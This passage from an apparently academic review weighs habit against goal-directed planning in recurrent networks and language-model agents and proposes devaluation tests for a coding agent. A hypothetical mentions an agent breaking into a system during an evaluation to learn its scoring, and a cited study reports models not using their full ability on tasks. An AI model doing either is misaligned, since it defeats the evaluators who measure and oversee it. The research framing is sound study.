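They see compelling evidence for planning in *On the biology of a large language model*, a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues in which a model wrote rhyming poems. Rhyme is a good test because the last word of a line limits what can sensibly come before it. Suppose a model has selected "sea" as the rhyme before it starts a line. If an experimenter replaces "sea" with "tree" inside the network, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it should change. If only the last word changed, the stored rhyme would be a prediction that did not guide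 the rest of the line.

A rhyme chosen in advance is a subgoal that guides the choice of several words and lasts until the end of the line. It shows that a model trained on prediction can work towards an end point, but pursuing one end point in one kind of text is not the same as having a drive.

### One network without separate levels

In *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* (2004), Botvinick and Plaut presented the main objection to inferring hierarchical levels from organised behaviour. They trained a single recurrent network, which carries its internal state from each step to the next, to make instant coffee and tea in a simulated kitchen. At each step, the network received a description of the object it was looking at and the object in its hand, and produced one action.

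One version of the coffee task has 37 steps. At step 9, the network is looking at a spoon it is already holding, and it must next look at the cup to stir. At step 17 its input is identical, but it must next look at the sugar bowl. The psychologist Karl Lashley argued in 1951 that a simple chain, in which each action triggers the next, can't explain cases like this, and that the actor must also have some representation of the wider sequence. Many later models built in this representation as a hierarchy, with a unit for making coffee above a unit for adding sugar, and so on down to single actions.

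Botvinick and Plaut's network has no such units. It learned from four versions of the coffee task, two versions of the tea task, and 267 single-step examples of what one might plausibly do in each situation. Both drinks used the same routines for adding sugar. When an instruction specified which drink to make, it appeared only on the first step, and the network had to carry that information in its internal state from then on.

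The network learned both tasks. When the researchers added random noise to its internal state, it made mistakes like those of distracted people. More noise produced errors like those of patients with apraxia, a disorder that impairs familiar tasks with objects. A system without separate levels can therefore produce routines nested inside larger tasks, shared skills and characteristic slips. Botvinick and Plaut argue that knowledge of a routine is spread across the connections of the whole network, and that each part of the network contributes to many behaviours.

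They also argued that strict hierarchies fit everyday routines badly. Their example is a waiter with three regular customers, who take zero, one and two spoonfuls of sugar. A single skill for adding sugar cannot cover all three cases, but three separate skills would ignore how much the cases have in common. A designer could add a setting for the amount, but then information from the upper level would shape what happens inside the skill, making the boundary between the levels less clear.

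Learning to store a sequence as a unit is also difficult, because the learner has to know where the sequence starts and ends, and recognising those boundaries may depend on already knowing the sequence. Kobayashi and colleagues' metacontroller suggests one solution. The network first learned to predict actions with no boundaries marked, and the metacontroller then found the boundaries in the network's activations.

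### The reply from Cooper and Shallice

Cooper and Shallice had built one of the hierarchical models that Botvinick and Plaut criticised. In *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior* (2006), they compared it with the recurrent network. They described the central disagreement as whether goals and schemas (stored representations of whole routines) help to cause behaviour. Cooper and Shallice held that they do, while Botvinick and Plaut treated them, at least for routine action, as only descriptions of what the network does. Cooper and Shallice ran further simulations, reported theoretical and empirical problems with the recurrent network, and favoured explicit goals and schemas that play a causal role.

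In *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, Botvinick and Plaut (2006) replied that many of these problems came from details of their program, and that their critics had underestimated what recurrent networks can do. In *Structured representations in the control of behavior cannot be so easily dismissed*, Cooper and Shallice (2006) rejected that defence and questioned the adjustments Botvinick and Plaut had made to their program. Since both sides can adjust their models to fit more of the evidence, a closer match to human behaviour is unlikely to settle the dispute.

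*A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* makes the more basic criticism that the recurrent network cannot account for the goal-directedness of human behaviour. The network was trained to reproduce correct sequences, not to obtain an outcome. If coffee became worthless, nothing in its training would lead it to stop making coffee. Botvinick and Plaut offered it as a theory of routine action, and an agent could combine a network like this at the lower level with a separate planner that decides which drink to make. *A connectionist approach to modelling the flexible control of routine activities* (Ruh, Cooper and Mareschal, 2009) moved in this direction by connecting a recurrent network that learns routines to a deliberative control system.

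Slips do not clearly favour either side. People tend to make them when moving from one part of a task to another, as a two-level account would suggest if the upper level sometimes chooses wrongly. But Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal, in *The Goal Circuit Model*, give a simpler explanation. Steps within a routine usually follow the same order, while the step after a routine depends on the task, so a single network would also be prone to errors at that transition. Botvinick and Bylsma repeatedly interrupted people making coffee and confirmed a prediction about how an interruption's effect depends on its timing within a subtask. They concluded that the result supports some models of routine action better than others. However, such interruptions cannot target one supposed level while sparing the other.

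### Interventions that could decide

An experimenter can disturb one supposed level of a network at a time. For example, a network might make both coffee and tea and add sugar to each in the same way. The experimenter uses probes to find the activations that carry the current task and those that carry the sugar routine, then changes one set while the network is adding sugar to coffee.

| Change made while adding sugar | If the levels are separate | If one blended state controls everything |
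|---|---|---|
| Replace the signal for coffee with the signal for tea | Finishes adding sugar as usual, then continues with tea | Makes mistakes while adding sugar |
| Erase the signal for the task | Finishes adding sugar, then cannot select the right next routine | Makes mistakes at once |
| Disable the activations for the sugar routine | Fails to add sugar in both tasks, but other routines survive | Also makes mistakes in other routines, such as adding cream |

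To check that these effects are specific, the experimenter should also make random changes of the same size. The activations should be found on one set of trials and tested on another. The results may well fall between the two columns. If they do, the experimenter should measure how much more a change to the task signal affects the choice of the next routine than it affects the steps within the current one.

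A network can also develop separable parts without a designer building them in. Kobayashi and colleagues' networks had no built-in hierarchy, yet a controller could redirect them to a different subgoal by making a simple change to their activations at mid-depth. In the grid world, each controller could alter the activations along at most 16 of 256 dimensions. This is evidence that something inside such a network corresponds to a subgoal, and it supports Cooper and Shallice's view that a representation of a goal can cause behaviour. It is also consistent with Botvinick and Plaut's point that organised behaviour can arise without built-in levels. Because a controller stayed on for the whole of each route, the results do not show whether the network would finish a skill if the subgoal signal disappeared halfway.

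None of these changes involves what the drink is worth. To test whether the choice of drink is planned while the skill that carries it out is reflexive, the experimenter needs a network whose input includes whether anyone wants coffee, and which has learned to make something else when nobody does. The experimenter would change that input while the network was adding sugar, and use a probe to check whether the activations that guide the choice of drink encoded the change. If they did, and the network still finished adding the sugar, it could not be because the network had failed to register the change, an explanation that is hard to exclude in a rat. The experimenter could then write the same change directly into those activations just before the next choice, and see whether the network abandoned coffee both there and in a second kitchen, where making coffee required different skills.

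## Language-model agents: what has been tested and what a test of both levels needs

A language-model agent works in turns: the model writes a command, reads the result, and writes the next command. An experimenter can devalue an outcome in the middle of a task by adding a sentence that tells the model the outcome is now worth less. This would be a simple way to compare how the agent responds to devaluation at choice points and inside a routine, but no published study appears to have done it. The nearest evidence comes from agents trained with two levels, and from measurements of how models without built-in levels plan and pursue goals.

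### Agents trained in two levels

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the options framework to language models. On every turn, the model writes KEEP or SWITCH, then its current subgoal, then its next action. If it writes KEEP, it repeats the previous subgoal. When the task is to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, the subgoals might be to find the cup, clean it, and put it away. The agent chooses each action based on what it currently observes, so a subgoal starts a closed-loop skill rather than a fixed list of commands.

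The reward usually comes only at the end of a task, and the agent has to work out which of many earlier decisions earned it. HiPER assigns this credit separately to actions, subgoals and switches. A segment is the run of turns during which one subgoal stays in force. Within a segment, the agent learns from the error in its prediction after each action:

action error = r + γ × V_next − V_low(s, o)

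V_low(s, o) is the return the agent expects from state s while it pursues subgoal o. V_next is the same estimate for the next state, except on the last turn of a segment. There it is V_high, the return the agent expects when it is about to choose a new subgoal. To learn which subgoals to choose, the agent treats the whole segment as one long step:

subgoal error = R + γᵏ × V_high(s′) − V_high(s)

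Here R is the discounted reward from the segment, k is its length in turns, and s′ is the state in which it ends. The credit for each action or subgoal adds up the errors that follow it, with later ones usually counting for less. For the decision to switch, the learning signal is

switching signal = (q − β) × [V_high(s) − V_low(s, o)]

where q is 1 if the agent switched and 0 if it did not, and β is the probability it had given to switching. Suppose a fresh choice is worth 0.8, the current subgoal is worth 0.6, and β is 0.3. The signal is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 after a switch and −0.3 × 0.2 = −0.06 after a decision to keep the subgoal. Both make switching more likely in that state in future.

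In option-critic, a similar comparison tended to shorten options. In HiPER, V_high is an average over the subgoals the agent might choose, so the current subgoal can have a higher value than a new choice, and the rule can lengthen or shorten segments. In training on household tasks, agents switched subgoals more often at first, then settled into keeping one for several turns. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026) is about keeping such segments stable.

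Peng and colleagues tested HiPER on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. They compared it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and GiGPO, the strongest earlier method. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs, for language models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Model and benchmark | PPO | GiGPO | HiPER |
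|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, ALFWorld | 68.2 | 86.7 | 95.3 |
| 1.5 billion, WebShop | 51.5 | 67.4 | 71.4 |
| 7 billion, ALFWorld | 82.8 | 90.8 | 97.4 |
| 7 billion, WebShop | 68.7 | 75.2 | 83.3 |

With the larger model, the biggest gain over GiGPO came on chores that involved finding and placing two objects, where the success rate rose from 79.2% to 95.5%.

Part of the improvement came from the written format alone. When the smaller model had to write a subgoal and a switching decision on every turn, PPO's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 68.2% to 81.3%, even though PPO still assigned credit as if there were only one level. HiPER's credit assignment accounts for the other 14 points. The format did not help GRPO, whose success rate fell from 71.1% to 69.8%.

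HiPER uses the same prompt to choose subgoals and actions, so any task information available when the model picks a subgoal is also available when it picks an action. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents*, Zhen, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave the lower level much less information. It receives only the current subtask, a running summary of progress on that subtask, and the latest observation, while the upper level also receives the task instruction. The lower level earns a reward of 1 for completing its subtask, whether or not the whole task succeeds. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this agent completed 97.0% of ALFWorld tasks that it had not seen in training, compared with 76.9% for the best earlier method in the comparison. Zhen and colleagues had another language model divide records of expert behaviour into subtasks, and first trained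 the agent to imitate those, rather than leaving it to discover its own subtasks.

The lower level in *Multi²* (2026) also works from a subgoal and an observation. In *HIPIF* (2026), the model checks after every step whether it has completed its subgoal, then writes either a new subgoal or another action. It doesn't check whether the subgoal is still worth completing, so this check would not stop an agent from cleaning a dirty cup that nobody wants any more.

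Zhen and colleagues' lower level never receives the instruction, so it would carry on if someone changed the instruction while it was running. The design alone is enough to predict that it would fail a local probe. A HiPER agent could write SWITCH on its next turn, but its benchmark scores do not show whether it would. ALFWorld always gives a reward of 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise, so the agent never had to respond to a task losing its reward. The scores also do not show that control is divided between two levels, since Nachum and colleagues found that hierarchy can improve results mainly through better exploration.

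### Signs of levels in models trained without them

Peng and colleagues designed HiPER after noticing that successful agents without built-in levels also worked in segments, each devoted to one subgoal. The chores could explain this pattern, because an agent must find a cup before cleaning it. Botvinick and Plaut's single network, which also had no built-in levels, made coffee in orderly stages.

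Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, looked for two levels in the reasoning that models write while solving math problems. They distinguished planning phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", from all other text, which they called execution. To find planning phrases automatically, they took sequences of three to five words or word parts from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions.

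They then followed eight models through reinforcement learning. In most of them, uncertainty about execution text, such as calculations, soon fell sharply. Later, their planning phrases became more varied, their solutions grew longer, and more of their answers were correct. The steps that followed a given planning phrase did not become more varied. Wang and colleagues conclude that models first master routine procedures and then learn new ways to combine them. They also had GPT-4o sort the errors in failed solutions and found that planning errors declined more than other errors.

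They next changed the training rule so that planning phrases received extra credit:

new credit = credit + 0.2 × |credit|

A credit of 0.5 for a phrase in a good solution became 0.6, and a credit of −0.5 for one in a bad solution became −0.4. This raised one model's accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 68.5% under the ordinary rule to 73.1%. Llama-3.1-8B improved on four of the six benchmarks and got worse on the other two.

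The order in which a model learns two things does not show that one controls the other. A single-level network might also get its arithmetic right first, because one error can make the answer wrong even when the approach is good. The classification is based on wording, and a model could write "let's try a different approach" without the phrase having much effect on what comes next. Wang and colleagues removed 30% of the phrases at random and the curves kept their shape, so the result does not depend on a few particular expressions. However, this does not test whether the phrases affect the steps that follow them. Longer solutions can also contain more kinds of phrase, which could account for some of the growing variety. In some of the stronger models, the early phase was short or absent.

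The extra credit for planning phrases is better evidence because it is an intervention. A more direct control would give the same bonus for an equal amount of other text. A correct answer was worth the same throughout training, so the experiments do not show whether a model would abandon a calculation once its result became useless.

### How fully a model pursues its goal

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how much of its ability a model uses for the goal it has been given. Their score is

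goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement had random error, so the model could improve its estimate of a block's height by measuring again. If two random blocks give a tower of 15 centimetres, the model would reach 18 using its full ability, and it actually reaches 17, then its score is 2/3 because it gained 2 of the 3 centimetres it could have gained over random choice. A model with little ability can still score 1 if it uses all of it.

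Everitt and colleagues estimated full ability by testing each part of the task separately. They asked the model only to estimate a block's height, recorded its errors, and simulated the tower it would build with errors of that size. Other tasks required dividing blocks into two towers of similar height, building the towers despite random disturbances, or doing all of this without knowing the heights in advance. They tested eight models, all from April 2025 or earlier, with 30 runs of each task for each number of blocks.

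Most models did not use their full ability. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor pair of towers. However, two of the models built a chosen arrangement as well within a larger task as when building it was the whole task. A loss of effort can therefore affect one part of a task and not another, and a single score for the whole episode would not show this.

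Everitt and colleagues also told one model that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". Its performance fell after this message and rose when they urged it to "really go for it". The discouraging message resembles a devaluation, but it came before the task began and applied to the whole task. The result doesn't show where in the task the model reduced its effort, or whether it would have switched to something more valuable.

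The score depends on the assumption that a model tries harder at a small task than at a large one. A model may also have learned in training to keep its answers short, and taking few measurements would serve that goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the goal stated in the prompt. They add that the number of measurements cannot show whether a model is acting from habit or deliberation, since it may measure repeatedly because it is stuck in a loop.

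*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes of the network's activations. The agent coped with changes that left a task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals influenced its behaviour. An agent that chooses the wrong routine in a devaluation test may therefore have been distracted by such a cue, and the test needs to allow for this.

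A report of a real incident could show which outcome an agent pursued outside such tests. For example, if an agent broke into a computer system during an evaluation, and its written reasoning suggested that it wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored, that would be evidence about its apparent goal. But it would not show whether the agent would have abandoned a step already under way if the score had stopped mattering. Testing this would require repeating the episode with only the outcome's value changed.

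### A devaluation test for language models

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose such a change of value for a different purpose: to find out whether compulsive behaviour comes from weak goal-directed control or from overly strong habits. In their design, an agent learns by reward to give certain responses to certain cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenters then make an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent, and test both copies without feedback.

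If goal-directed control is weak, the agent should keep responding for the worthless outcome after both short and long training, and it should have learned little about which response earns which outcome. If habits are too strong, it should keep responding only after long training, and it should still have learned which response earns which outcome. In that case, silencing the link from cue to response inside the network should restore its sensitivity to the outcome. Schulz and Scheuber have not run this test. The test also treats each response as a single unit, so it would not show whether an agent checks an outcome's worth when it chooses a routine but not while carrying it out.

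### Finding the routines of a coding agent

A test with a coding agent could provide the missing comparison. Suppose researchers use reward to train the agent to publish updates to the Windows and Mac versions of a program. Each update takes six commands: change the version number, run the tests, build the package, sign it, upload it, and post a notice. The agent then chooses which version to update next. Both kinds of update earn the same credit until the researchers make one worthless.

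The researchers should use separate runs to locate the agent's routines before they change any values. Inside a well-practised routine, the next command should be almost certain. They can measure the uncertainty in bits with the entropy formula that Garr and Delamater applied to rats' lever presses, without dividing by log₂ 4. The uncertainty is 1 bit when the agent is equally likely to start on either version, but only 0.14 bits when it gives one command a probability of 98% and another 2%.

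High uncertainty does not by itself mark a choice point. Wang and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the tokens with the highest uncertainty belonged to planning phrases, and many of the rest could reflect variations in wording or calculation. The researchers should therefore group commands that have the same effect before measuring uncertainty. They can also check whether the agent writes more reasoning before it chooses a version than before it signs a package. HiPER's agents mark their own boundaries with the word SWITCH, but researchers should check these labels in the same way, because they may not match the moments when the agent could change course.

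Breaking the signing tool partway through would help show whether the routine is open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop routine would still upload the unsigned package, while a closed-loop skill would deal with the error first.

### Changing the outcome's worth at different points

Researchers can let a language-model agent work up to a chosen point and then copy it exactly, including its conversation so far. They can tell one copy that Mac updates have become worthless and the other that Windows updates have. The two messages should match in length and wording. Some pairs of copies should receive the news just before the agent chooses a version, and others after the first, third or fifth command of the Mac routine. In half of the experiment, Windows should take the place of Mac. As in an extinction test, the agent should not see any credits after the news.

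The effect of devaluation at each position is

effect = P(next command continues towards a Mac update, Windows worthless) − P(same, Mac worthless)

At the choice point, continuing means starting the Mac routine. The quantity to estimate is the interaction between devaluation and position:

interaction = effect at the choice point − effect inside the routine

The table gives invented values for three kinds of agent, in percentage points.

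| Agent | Effect at the choice point | Effect inside the routine | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned choice, reflexive routines | 90 | 2 | 88 |
| Planning at every step | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Cached values throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The interaction is zero for both single-level agents, so researchers also need to measure the effect at the choice point to tell the two agents apart. With 200 independent runs in each of the four conditions, the standard error of the interaction would be at most about 7 percentage points. More runs of one trained agent would make the estimates for that agent more precise, but researchers would need to test several separately trained agents to support a claim about what training usually produces.

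Probabilities close to 0 or 100% can exaggerate an interaction. Suppose devaluation lowers the agent's probability of continuing from 95% to 5% at the choice point and from 98% to 90% inside the routine. These are drops of 90 and 8 percentage points, a ratio of about 11 to 1. In log odds, which allow for the limited room near the ends of the scale, the drops are 5.9 and 1.7, a ratio of about 3.5 to 1. The interaction is still there, but it is weaker than the percentages suggest.

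The agent might also have a good reason to finish, because a half-published update could leave the program broken. The researchers should therefore provide a command that cancels the update and restores the files, and the agent should have used it in training. Stopping should also save something, such as part of a limited budget of commands. Otherwise, even an agent that plans every step might finish a worthless update because it loses nothing by doing so.

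### Whether the agent understood the change

In the human experiments, some apparent habits were probably failed devaluations. With a language model, researchers can make another copy when the news arrives and ask it which updates still earn credit, without disturbing the copy that is continuing the routine. But a correct answer is not enough to show that the devaluation worked, because a model may state a fact and fail to act on it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should measure again but did not.

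A second copy should therefore choose afresh between the two versions, with the same conversation history but the unfinished update cancelled. If this copy chooses Windows while the original continues the Mac update, the news was clear enough to guide a choice at that point. Probes could check whether the original's activations also represented the news.

An agent may treat a message that nobody wants Mac updates any more as an instruction. If it stops, it could be obeying that message, and if it continues, it could be obeying an earlier request to finish the job. Neither result would show how the agent values the update. The prompt should therefore not tell the agent which update to produce, and the agent should find out for itself that demand has ended, for example from a sales file with no remaining Mac users. If the agent stops for a direct message but not for an equally clear fact, it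 is probably following instructions.

As another control, the researchers could give the agent a harmless instruction in the middle of the routine, such as to rename the package. If the agent renames the package but continues with a worthless update, it is reading new messages, so inattention cannot explain its failure to stop.

Experimenters could change the outcome's value through rewards instead of messages. The agent could publish Mac updates for a while with a separate one-command tool and earn nothing, much as experimenters pair food with illness away from the lever. A control copy should use the same tool equally often but still earn credit, because the extra training might affect the Mac routine directly. Schulz and Scheuber describe an earlier experiment of their own in which rewards alone changed a small language model. In each of 16 pairs of identical copies, both copies performed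 the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. In all 16 pairs, that copy later learned a new task faster than the other. The experiment did not test habits, but it suggests that a language model can learn from whether its actions affect its rewards without being told whether they do.

### A model that can always reread the news

A language model computes each new token from everything in its context, including a message that has just arrived. Unless the design hides that message from the lower level, the agent need not finish a routine it has started. Stopping the routine at once would therefore not rule out skills, since the agent may be able to interrupt them.

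The test should allow only one command per turn. If the agent writes all six commands in one script, the computer runs them without the model reading anything in between, so the news cannot affect them and a failure to respond to it would be trivial.

An agent can also continue a routine because its earlier commands are still in the conversation. Once the conversation contains the first three steps of a familiar sequence, the fourth is a likely continuation of the text, however important the update is. To test for this, the researchers could give one copy of the agent the full conversation and another a fresh conversation with the same half-finished files, then give both the update. If only the first copy continues, the record is sustaining the routine. That result would not show whether the agent has two levels, because a two-level agent could use the record to keep track of its current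 skill, and a single-level predictor of text would also continue the sequence.

The model before training is a useful comparison. In one version of this control, which Schulz and Scheuber call a "told copy", the untrained model is given a description of the training but does not go through it. If it also finishes worthless updates when given the same record, the text is enough to produce the behaviour, and the reward training need not have created a skill. The told copy must first be tested on another task to confirm that it can use such a description, since a small model might fail to understand it.

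### Familiar cues and new situations

In the two-level account, familiar cues should guide the steps of a routine but not decide which routine to start. Suppose the agent has always seen a particular checklist before updating the Mac version. Once Mac updates become worthless, researchers could show it the checklist when it chooses which version to update. An agent that plans should still choose Windows, while one driven by cues should start the Mac routine. To measure how much any distraction affects the choice, researchers could show another copy of the agent an equally prominent but unfamiliar file.

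For the shared-drive test, the agent could also learn to publish either version through a web form that uses none of the six commands. After the devaluation, it should avoid publishing Mac updates through the form on its first opportunity, but still publish Windows updates. A third setting, with a publishing tool the agent has never used, would show whether the preference extends beyond the situations in its training.

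Even this would not prove that the agent plans. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that animals' responses to a change in reward fit another mechanism, the successor representation. An agent of this kind stores which states usually follow each choice and multiplies those stored predictions by what the states are worth now:

value = sum over future states of (expected discounted visits × present worth)

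If the agent has stored the prediction that the Mac routine leads to a Mac update, it will avoid the routine as soon as the update becomes worthless, without working through the steps. To separate this from planning, the researchers could swap what the two routines produce and let the agent read the changed build files. With Mac updates still worthless, a planner should choose the old Mac routine, because it now produces a Windows update. An agent that relies on its stored predictions would keep avoiding that routine until it had learned the new result.

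A language model may also have read about rats that keep working for food they no longer want, and could reproduce the pattern without having formed a habit. Schulz and Scheuber suggest asking models from other developers to predict an experiment's result in advance. They tried this on a published study in which GPT-4's scores on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read a relaxation text. Three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both changes. If outside models could also predict the interaction from the coding agent's conversation, we could not tell from the agent's behaviour alone whether it was following a trained routine or continuing familiar text. A stronger test would be to change the activations that represent the outcome's value while keeping the conversation the same, because then differences in what the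 model had read could not explain any change in behaviour.
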